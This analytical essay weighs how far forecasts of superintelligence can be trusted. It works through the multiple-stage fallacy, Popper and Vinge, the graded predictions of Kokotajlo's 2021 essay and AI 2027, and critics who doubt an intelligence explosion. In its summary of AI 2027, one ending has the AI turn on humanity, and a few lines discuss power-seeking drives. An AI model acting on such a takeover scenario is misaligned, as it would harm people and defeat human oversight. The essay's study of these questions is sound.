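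Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. The Alignment Forum's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes his main example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver argued that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination and had at best a 50% chance at each, making his overall chance less than 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, and Trump won the nomination.

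Yudkowsky sees three mistakes in such calculations. The first is treating the steps as though they were independent. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should raise the odds for the fifth. The effect can be very large. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI progress stays fast, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance, and a 20% chance that it stalls, in which case each has a 20% chance. Each step taken alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all ten is now

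0.8 × 0.95^10 + 0.2 × 0.2^10

or about 48%, compared with 11% for independent steps.

The second mistake is to forget other routes to the same outcome. If three unrelated ten-step stories all end in superintelligence and each has an 11% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 29%. Finally, people tend to choose moderate probabilities over figures such as 97%, so a sceptic can make anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

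In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the software engineer Jeff Kaufman defended the method of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. He had used it to estimate the chance that people frozen after death could be revived, and Yudkowsky had called his calculation an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, as the rule requires, and that he saw only one serious route to success. He agreed that it is hard to imagine four surprising events and then revise one's beliefs as much as one would after seeing them. But businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get past each stage, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the total.

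Kaufman is right that multiplying the probabilities is sound, so any dispute about a particular result has to be about the numbers multiplied. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also used conditional probabilities, so the structure of their calculation answers the first objection. Whether they raised the later probabilities far enough is a matter of judgement, and their deadline is 17 years away.

People who want an event to look likely can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post, points out that they can list many routes to the event, overestimate each one slightly and add up the probabilities. Five routes at 20% each add up to 100%, but if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%.

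Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to happen exactly as told. This conjunction argument is very strong against the full scenario but much weaker against its outcome. A reader who finds 20 implausible details in a story about superintelligence has good reason to reject the story, but has learned little about whether superintelligence will arrive.

### Popper: nobody can know tomorrow's discoveries today

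Some critics think detailed scenarios have a more fundamental problem than arithmetic. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper claimed to have proved that nobody can predict the course of history. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out his argument in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences history, nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, and therefore nobody can predict history. Popper supported the second step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*), since if we could, we would know it already.

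The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb gives the example of a Stone Age forecaster who has to predict the wheel. To describe a wheel well enough to predict it, the forecaster would already need to know most of what it takes to build one.

One reply is that people can foresee an invention in outline. At the start of the twentieth century, some predicted television without knowing how to make one. Mises Wire prefers the more direct reply that Popper's second step is true only by definition. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now, so nobody knows any of it now. That definition doesn't establish how much such knowledge there will be, or prevent anyone from correctly predicting what people will later accept. Even if Popper were right about history as a whole, someone could still know one important thing about the future.

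These replies show that Popper's argument is not a logical proof, but a practical difficulty remains. Nobody in 2012 could have written a scenario that explained the transformer design of 2017, because explaining it would have meant inventing it. A forecaster could, however, have predicted that larger networks would do better, since that required no new idea. Popper's argument is therefore a serious problem for a scenario whose later steps need inventions that nobody can yet describe, but a minor one for a scenario about new uses of existing inventions.

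A probability that is hard to estimate also isn't necessarily low. The mathematician Olle Häggström argued this in *No nonsense* (2013) against his colleague David Sumpter, who had compared an intelligence explosion with getting a robot to walk for two minutes in a gust of wind. Häggström took Sumpter to mean that the explosion must be very unlikely because it is so much harder than the robot's walk. He replied that a half marathon is many times harder than its first 500 metres, but that he had finished all 16 he had started. He put his chance of completing the next one at 97%, and its first 500 metres at 99.5%.

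Sumpter answered that he had never called the explosion unlikely, and that the race was a poor comparison because there is plenty of data on runners. For an intelligence explosion, he could build many plausible models, only some of which predict one, and he had no data to choose between them. That was a fair description of the problem in 2013. Forecasters now have more data, but they still disagree about the most important assumption, how strongly AI will speed up its own development.

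### Vinge: nobody can foresee a smarter mind

Vinge, whose 30-year forecast of superhuman intelligence expired in 2023, gave a different reason for doubting scenarios. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their strangest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon reached something unknowable. An author can't work out what a much cleverer being would do, since anyone who could always find its best move would be as clever as it is.

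*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, uses the example of Deep Blue to argue that when an agent is sufficiently intelligent, a forecaster should become less sure of its actions and more sure of the outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, or they would have been chess champions themselves. But they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than any single move in it.

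The reply depends on knowing what the agent wants. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, but today's developers can't determine a neural network's goals by inspecting it. Chess also has only three possible results. Omohundro tried to avoid the need to know an agent's goal by asking what nearly every goal would require, but the evidence for the drives he proposed is so far mixed.

Vinge later stated the limit more modestly. In a reply that Hanson (1998) posted under the title *Singularity*, he wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than the advances of the past, which does not make it completely unknowable. Under this weaker limit, an author can describe the years before superintelligence about as well as any other period of rapid change, but should be much vaguer about the years after. Most scenarios keep the same level of detail throughout.

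### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like". He predicted what would happen in AI in 2022, then what would follow from that in 2023, and so on to 2026. He didn't expect all of it to come true. The essay is now the example people usually give of a successful scenario.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a forum post, picked out 35 predictions from the essay's first three years and graded them on the scale that Arb Research had used for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein:

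| Grade | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The grader gave Kokotajlo's predictions an average of 1.43 out of 2 for correctness, although the counts in the table imply 1.34. Asimov's averaged 0.82, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, while Kokotajlo was predicting at most about three. The share of Kokotajlo's predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. His predictions about technology were more accurate than those about society.

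The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several marks after hearing from Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo, and other people would have marked some items differently. One of the predictions that most impressed the grader was that developers would not train substantially bigger models in 2024. Collier (2026) points out in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, that developers did train some bigger models that year.

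Still, Kokotajlo's main predictions clearly came true. He predicted training runs costing more than $100 million, and revenue high enough to recover the cost within about a year. He predicted American limits on chip exports, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He also wrote that by 2025 making models bigger would no longer be the exciting part, and that developers would make them "run longer in bureaucracies of various designs before giving answers". These bureaucracies were groups of models that call on each other and check each other's work, much like today's agents. He expected models to write notes to themselves as they worked, which developers now call chain of thought.

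Popper's argument hardly applied to Kokotajlo's forecast, because each idea in it was a short step from one that people already had. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had looked at existing technology and asked what the obvious next step would be. He reasoned that once a model could predict text, developers would train it to hold a conversation, and then to produce a lot of text to reach a better answer. He thinks getting the years nearly right was partly luck.

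He was wrong about propaganda. He expected AI to make political persuasion and censorship so effective that liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate internet services by 2026. Social networks did split somewhat along political lines, but AI was not the main reason. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse. He thought enthusiasm would fade that year because chatbots would already have found most of their users. His prediction of hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 was too low, as more than a billion people now use AI.

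One of Kokotajlo's mistakes shows that a forecast can get an intermediate step wrong and still get the outcome right. He thought developers would create agents by training language models to play games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. An AI called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, but useful agents came from training on mathematics, programming and web research. They still appeared roughly when he said they would. Yudkowsky accuses people who multiply the probabilities of each step in a forecast of forgetting that the outcome can happen by a different route.

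The essay's record also looks a little better than it should, because people chose to grade it for having done well. Nobody has graded every AI scenario from 2021, so we don't know how many equally careful authors were badly wrong. Among many such authors, one might have got the years right by luck.

### The most likely year and the median

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four colleagues published a longer scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In their story, AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025 and get good at programming in 2026. In 2027 they speed up AI research so much that an intelligence explosion follows, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. China steals the leading American model, and both governments neglect safety as they race. The story has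 two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI eventually turns on humanity. In the other, developers slow down, and a small group of executives and officials ends up with enormous power.

Most of the authors expected the events of *AI 2027* to happen later than the title suggests, although many readers took it as their forecast. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, which can be earlier than the median, the year by which they gave the events an even chance of happening. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the scenario, explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the others' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as faster than about 80% of the futures they considered possible.

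The two measures differ because AI can arrive only a few years earlier than expected, but decades later. Suppose that the wait follows a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, with a median of *m* years and a spread of *σ*. The most likely wait is then

*m* × e^(−*σ*²)

A forecaster who in April 2025 gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within four years and a 90% chance within 11 would have a *σ* of about 0.8. Their median date would be April 2029 and their most likely date would be in May 2027, but they would give only about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027.

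The authors added a note saying this in November 2025, seven months after publication. They could have avoided the confusion by setting the story in their median year, but Alexander says 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

### The grades for AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario's many numerical predictions. They compared the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They estimated the overall pace at about 0.65 in February 2026 and, with more data, at about 0.75 by July.

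| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
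| Gap between the best American and Chinese models in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
| Leading company secure against criminal gangs and insiders by mid-2026 | Yes | Probably not |

The last three rows draw on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The largest error it reports is that the public was not nearly as concerned about AI as the scenario implied, at least in the survey the authors chose as their measure. They now wonder whether that survey was a good choice. But the scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", described the period well.

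The AI Futures Project also checked the story sentence by sentence and judged most of the descriptions of 2025 accurate. Some of these were easy to get right. The scenario's account of how companies write down rules for their models was already true at publication, as its authors acknowledge, and the predictions for mid-2025 were made only a few months ahead.

The overall pace depends heavily on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the measures. Their figure of 0.65 gives each category equal weight. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. They chose the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they didn't want to dominate the result. Reassuringly, this choice makes their forecast look less accurate. When they regraded in August, they got a range of 0.7 to 0.9, but they had dropped the predictions about mid-2025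 test scores, including their clear miss on SWE-Bench Verified, because they were old. Some of the improvement since February may come from dropping them.

Two predictions for the end of 2026 now differ widely in how accurate they look. The forecasters expected AI to be speeding up AI software research by a factor of 1.9. In February they thought progress toward this was well behind schedule, partly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting level. If METR's November findings about Anthropic are right, AI has already made overall progress there about 1.7 times as fast, so the prediction may have been close for at least one company. The prediction for the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, looks much further off. In a typical run of the forecasters' original model that matched the scenario's dates, AI could complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours,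 at an 80% success rate. METR's best figure in November was 27 hours, even at the less demanding 50% success rate.

AI companies' revenue is ahead of the scenario's forecast. The scenario projected that the leading company would be earning $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning more than $100 billion a year, so at least one of them was already earning more than $50 billion.

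### Objections to the model behind the story

Critics have objected more to the calculations behind AI 2027 than to its account of 2025. One complaint is that the calculations rest on guesses. AI 2027 estimates that people working without AI would need about 19 years to get AI from the level of the best human researchers to far beyond it. It then estimates that AI matching the best human researchers would speed the work up 25 times, which reduces the time to nine months. Nobody has evidence that the first number should be 19 rather than five or 100. If it were 100, the same step would take four years.

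Critics also objected that the forecasters had assumed an accelerating curve for time horizons, so the date came largely from the choice of curve. The forecasters admit that a graph they published contained an error. Time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace the model actually predicted. They have since replaced the model.

Lifland had never fully trusted the old forecast. Its median for a superhuman programmer was December 2028, but he gave 2030 as his own, to allow for unnoticed mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Readers of the scenario could find these doubts only in the supplementary material. Alexander had rewritten the story to make it engaging, and judging by Tversky and Kahneman's evidence, vivid writing and clear causes would make the events seem more probable than the authors believed they were.

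### From five years to fifty

Collier told Kokotajlo that the success of his 2021 essay made AI 2027 more frightening, and asked how much that success should count. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. He suggested measuring how far a forecast reaches by technological changes instead of years. The 2021 essay covered three changes, from programs that predict text to programs that write it, then to chain of thought, and then to agents. AI 2027 covers fewer years but many more changes, including large organisations of AIs, models that keep learning as they work, entirely new designs and the intelligence explosion itself. He expects AI 2027 to be harder to get right.

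Scenarios that reach to 2050 or beyond call for more caution because they have to describe even more changes. The graded predictions in AI 2027 also don't cover the period that matters most. Nearly all the ones that have come true describe AI as a product that people use, while the story's conclusions depend on what happens once AI does the research, so a person could predict 2025 and 2026 almost perfectly without having any special insight into 2028.

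The pace method gives a rough idea of how short-range errors might grow. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 0.65 of the story's speed, the period from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In a 35-year scenario, the final events would come 12 years late at a pace of 0.75 and 19 years late at 0.65. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the events happen in the right order and that the pace stays constant. Over 35 years, something the author left out would probably matter more than the pace.

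Society is also hard to predict. Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up better than his predictions about propaganda and public enthusiasm, and AI 2027 was least accurate about public opinion and China. Politics and public opinion are mostly background in a scenario about the next two years, but they become central in a scenario about the next 30 because governments and voters have time to react.

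Collier, who describes herself as a sensible moderate by instinct, offers a separate argument for taking bold scenarios seriously. She says wildly optimistic futurists have so far been right about AI more often than moderates have. Kokotajlo agrees, though he concedes that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic expected AGI by now. The surveys and panels described earlier also mostly underestimated progress. This record is evidence for correcting cautious forecasts toward faster progress, as long as present methods keep working, but it is weak evidence for any particular scenario. In the decades before 2012, the record would have supported correcting forecasts toward slower progress.

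### Forecasts that change what they predict

People read scenarios and act on them, so a forecast can change its own chance of coming true. The RAND study examined this in theory by looking for a probability that would still be correct after it was announced. Forecasts about AI now provide practical examples.

Some forecasts help fulfil themselves. Kokotajlo says Legg concluded in the 2000s that human-level AI would come in the late 2020s, and founded DeepMind for that reason. If the forecast comes true, it will be partly because DeepMind did so much of the work. Investors do the same on a smaller scale. *Introducing AI 2027* mentions a venture capital firm that expected rapid progress and bought an early stake in Anthropic. The money helped Anthropic build what the firm expected. A prediction of rapid progress can therefore be correct because enough people with money believe it, even if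 its author understands nothing about intelligence.

Other forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. Before 2000, engineers warned that computers would fail when the date changed, companies spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people then concluded that the warnings had been foolish. The same could happen to AI 2027. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* reports that the website had nearly a million visits and that Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario. The AI Futures Project has since published proposals for regulating the pace of AI development and a plan called *AI 2040*, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The scenario's authors, who said in 2025 that their goal was accuracy and that the story was not a recommendation, are now working to prevent one of its endings.

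Forecasts that change what governments do are hard to score. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act, and that without a warning there is a 20% chance that they act. The overall chance of disaster is then 34%. If publishing the forecast raises the chance of action to 60%, the chance of disaster falls to 22%. A forecaster who publishes 34% makes that figure wrong by publishing it, while one who publishes 22% will look complacent to anyone who ignores the warning's effect. If the disaster doesn't happen, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning.

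A scenario can also make the events it describes more likely. A story in which two countries race for superintelligence may persuade officials to slow down, or it may convince them that the other side is already racing and that slowing down is too risky. Nobody knows which effect is larger for AI 2027.

One way to keep a forecast from affecting its own accuracy is to predict only what would happen without interference. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters announced that their dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming it all along. This assumption makes the forecasts harder to test. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2030, the forecasters and their critics will have to agree on whether anyone slowed development, and by how much.

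### What scenarios are for

AI 2027 describes predicting superhuman AI as an "impossible task", comparable to predicting how a third world war would go. It offers a scenario anyway, for the same reason that the American military runs exercises about a war over Taiwan. Such an exercise can reveal, for example, that ammunition would run out in the second week, even if a real war would not follow the script.

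Kokotajlo says that writing out a full scenario tests an idea in a way that giving a probability doesn't. The author may find that a possibility that sounded absurd consists of sensible steps, or that one that sounded reasonable has a gap they can't fix. He encourages people to write scenarios in addition to making ordinary forecasts with dates and probabilities. Scenarios also help people find out what they disagree about. Two people can argue for hours about whether AI will develop "fast" or "slowly" before discovering that they imagine the same events.

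Writing a story about the future sometimes raises a question that nobody had thought to ask. While writing about 2026, Kokotajlo realised that millions of people would ask chatbots whether they had feelings, which a list of questions about test scores would not have led him to consider. Companies would have to decide how their chatbots should answer, and he predicted that they would begin with flat denials and later move to something more interesting. He was partly right. Anthropic, for one, has put a lot of effort into shaping how its models describe themselves.

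However, an author can write a detailed scenario without doing the calculations needed to check it. Kokotajlo also predicted that AI assistants would play video games with their users, because developers already knew how to train AI on games. He now says he should have worked out the cost. A model has to process a huge number of images to follow a game, and companies would earn little extra from offering it.

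Tversky and Kahneman, who showed how scenarios can mislead, also thought them useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability. For example, if a reader gives a 3% chance to one detailed story that ends in superintelligence by 2040, the chance of superintelligence by 2040 must be at least 3%. A reader who had put it at 1% has to change one of the two estimates.

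## Could AI transform the world without becoming superintelligent?

AI might transform society without ever becoming superintelligent, so a scenario can describe the next few years well and still be wrong to end in superintelligence. Critics who doubt that ending disagree about why. Some think intelligence has limits or is not a single quantity, and others think each improvement makes the next one harder. A third group expects many bounded services instead of one powerful mind, and a fourth expects institutions to slow everything down. Evidence against one of these arguments often doesn't weaken the others.

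### Can anything be smarter than people in general?

In The Technium's 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but neither is smarter than a person overall. Kelly expects hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things but none better at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. Similarly, machines can already outrun and outlift any human, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly still expects AI to "touch and remake everything in our lives" by the end of the century.

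The first half of this argument fits today's AI well. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, describes AI as having a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities that no single number can summarize without arbitrary choices. Patel (2026) notes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos.

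Later evidence fits the argument about trade-offs less well. Kelly wrote that a general-purpose system can't outperform specialised ones, but researchers invented the transformer for translation and then found that it also worked for predicting text and generating images. Patel says GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything, so gains in mathematics have not come at the expense of other skills. Kelly also found no evidence that AI's performance, as opposed to the resources spent on it, was growing exponentially. METR's time horizons now provide some, although the length of a task doesn't measure intelligence.

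Even if intelligence has many dimensions, a machine could surpass people on all of them, and it would then be more intelligent however the dimensions were weighted. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, finds his case unconvincing and considers superhuman machines quite possible within our lifetimes. Kelly does show that superintelligence is a demanding standard. AI has to surpass people on nearly every dimension to meet it, but could transform the economy by surpassing them on half.

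François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network library, argued in 2017 that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as much as on a brain. He observed that people with exceptional IQs rarely gain exceptional power, and that building a superhuman AI would take a whole civilisation rather than one person. He concluded that an AI would be no more able than a person to design something greater than itself.

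Chollet had made a version of Bruce Edmonds's argument that no method does well on all possible problems. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky replied that the real world has regularities that a general learner can exploit. For example, if a coin lands heads 73% of the time, someone who starts out ignorant of this and applies Laplace's rule will, after a few hundred flips, predict it almost as well as someone who knew the figure all along.

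Yudkowsky also argued that the achievements of the cleverest people don't show the limits of what is possible, because all human brains share nearly the same design. People have walked on the Moon, even though the smartest chimpanzees can't build rockets. He questioned how much people gain by working together, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online.

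Later evidence counts against some of Chollet's supporting claims. He described AI as "hyper specialized", which is no longer true of the leading models. He also wrote that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920, but *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI produced hundreds of important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to reach. His claim that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI labour is now speeding up work at Anthropic.

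Chollet's emphasis on the environment has held up better, since AI has improved fastest where it can practise against an automatic checker. He also warns against reading too much into success on ARC-AGI-1, his own test of adaptability. In a 2025 remark quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, he called it the most basic test of its kind and said that only a system almost unable to adapt would fail it.

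### Limits on prediction

The world's unpredictability may also limit what intelligence can achieve. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that uncertainty builds up so quickly in forecasts that extra computing power doesn't help past some horizon. He thought this fundamentally limited anyone's ability to make intelligent decisions. In weather forecasting, for example, if small measurement errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only 20 days.

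Kaj Sotala, co-author of the 2012 study of AI predictions, accepts that such limits exist but denies that they set a useful upper bound on AI's abilities. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), he argues that people may be nowhere near them, based partly on evidence from superforecasters. In the first year of Tetlock's tournament, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.185 for the other participants, and were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects. They did well largely by thinking through more of the ways an event might or might not happen, which a machine could do far more thoroughly.

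Sotala concludes that nobody has established a minimum time for AI to pass the human level, and that a leap within days or weeks remains plausible. His argument shows only that such a leap can't be ruled out, not that it is likely.

Some of the research he cites also suggests which fields might put a low limit on performance. People become expert only in fields with stable patterns and quick, clear feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau listed chess masters, weather forecasters and test pilots among the professions that perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly. If a field has no patterns to find, a superintelligence would do no better in it than a person. That would not make people much safer, because an AI doesn't need to predict share prices to design a weapon.

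### Does self-improvement run out?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that better designers will keep finding better designs fast enough. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this assumption has too little support. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends the hypothesis, envisions machines as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice.

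*Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post, sets out Thorstad's reasons. One is that long periods of exponential or faster growth are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence. Another is that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, as has happened in agriculture and drug development. Even a slight decline in research productivity matters if it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

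A simple model shows how much. Suppose that the first round doubles an AI's research ability, and that each later round brings only a fraction *f* as many doublings as the one before. The total number of doublings, however many rounds there are, is then

1 / (1 − *f*)

| Each round's gain as a share of the last (*f*) | Total doublings | Final ability compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 times |
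| 70% | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 85% | 6.7 | 100 times |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 times |
| 95% | 20 | 1 million times |

Diminishing returns could therefore lead to either outcome. At 70%, the process levels off after a useful improvement. At 90%, ability eventually grows by three orders of magnitude, and if each round takes six months, it is about 90 times the starting level after five years. Thorstad is right that defenders of the hypothesis need evidence that returns fall slowly, but his opponents can also ask him for evidence that they fall fast.

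Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the present self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model of the present loop, a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further improvement of only 1–2%, and later gains soon shrink to almost nothing. He argues that developers have kept up the pace only by spending exponentially more, and that they may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing down.

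Naam published this in September 2026 and saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report on Anthropic, published six weeks later, suggests that the loop is stronger than he thought, at least in one company. But a single rise in the rate of progress can't show whether the loop sustains itself. If it does, the faster progress will produce a further rise without a matching increase in computing power or staff. No AI yet improves itself without people, so Thorstad's main claim remains untested.

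Superintelligence doesn't require an intelligence explosion. AI could pass the best humans at virtually everything through decades of slowing progress and then level off. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about the explosion and expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" either way. If Thorstad and Naam are right, forecasts that superintelligence will arrive within months of automated research will be wrong, but a forecast for 2060 could still be right.

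### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) objects to the picture of superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals. He traces this picture to an idealised model of human decision-makers. He instead proposes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a chip.

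Drexler argued in his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* that AI comes from research and development, which consists of tasks that developers can automate one by one. Each success makes it quicker to build the next service. Eventually, people could get a new service for almost any task on request, which would amount to general intelligence without anyone having built a general agent. Agents would still exist, but in his 2018 talk for EA Global, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described them as products rather than the centre of the system. He called automated development the short path to superintelligence, so he was not predicting weak AI.

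Developers have automated their own research piece by piece, much as Drexler described. By August 2026, Anthropic's models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to figures Patel cites. The resulting systems are less like the ones Drexler described. Companies sell many services, but a few very general models provide most of them. Companies also promote agents that work for hours on whatever the customer asks, so often only an instruction limits what each service does.

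Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). One reason for doubt is that an owner would pay a great deal for an agent that could earn money with almost no supervision, which a set of separate services doesn't offer. Yudkowsky gave another reason in his reply to Chollet. He argued that it makes little practical difference whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred if it behaves from the outside as though it were pursuing a goal. A translation service and a chip-design service don't behave that way on their own, but they might if someone connects them to a planner and tells it to make as much money as possible.

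Whether such a collection is superintelligent depends on the definition. Good wrote of "a machine", which suggests one system. Bostrom wrote of "any intellect", and his book allows for a collective superintelligence made of many lesser minds. By that standard, a set of narrow systems could qualify if together they greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains. Kelly would presumably disagree, just as he denies that cranes and cars together make a superhuman athlete. But a user who types a request and gets the best available service wouldn't notice whether one system or many were behind it.

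Testing such a collection on single tasks could miss an important weakness. If it is superhuman at 95% of cognitive tasks, which is arguably "virtually all", and a project requires 20 different tasks chosen at random, the chance that it is superhuman at all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. People would still have to do part of most projects and decide which projects were worth starting.

Some writers already use "superintelligence" more loosely. Naam says that "narrow superintelligence" exists today, and Mowshowitz applies the term to a system that can fully automate AI research, even if it can't do every other kind of digital work. If someone forecasts "superintelligence by 2030" without saying whether a system that excels in one field would count, or a collection of such systems, a judge could mark the forecast right or wrong.

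### The pace of institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that factors outside the technology itself limit AI's impact. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call it "normal" because they expect it to transform society as those technologies did, over decades and with people in control. They describe superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

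They distinguish three stages: invention produces new methods, such as language models; innovation turns those methods into products; and adoption happens when people and organisations decide to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the limits on the later stages depend more on user training, regulation and habit than on the model's capability. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later explanation of the thesis, describes a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society.

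One slow stage can limit how much AI speeds up a whole process, such as developing a drug. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for discovery and six for trials. An AI that makes discovery 100 times faster cuts the total to just over six years, so drugs arrive about 1.7 times as fast. An AI that makes discovery a million times faster would hardly improve on that. Kelly made the same point against what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that cells would still grow at their own speed, and that physicists a thousand times cleverer would still need a particle collider.

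Results so far are compatible with this position. AI companies' revenue has grown extremely fast, but AI has barely affected employment or national output. But someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2028 would also have predicted little economic effect by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities and said they were describing a median outcome, so their decades-long forecast will be hard to score for a long time.

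The industry that matters most for superintelligence has adopted AI quickly. AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals or regulators before using their own models, and the jump in Anthropic's figures from less than 1% to 26% took six months. Slow adoption elsewhere could limit AI's effects on society without delaying superintelligence. Yudkowsky also argues that capable agents find ways around bottlenecks, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing. In the drug example, AI might replace some trials with simulations or find treatments that work so well that smaller trials are enough.

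*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 forum post, grants that adoption is slow and that benchmarks often fail to measure usefulness. But it argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and that comparisons with electricity understate that possibility.

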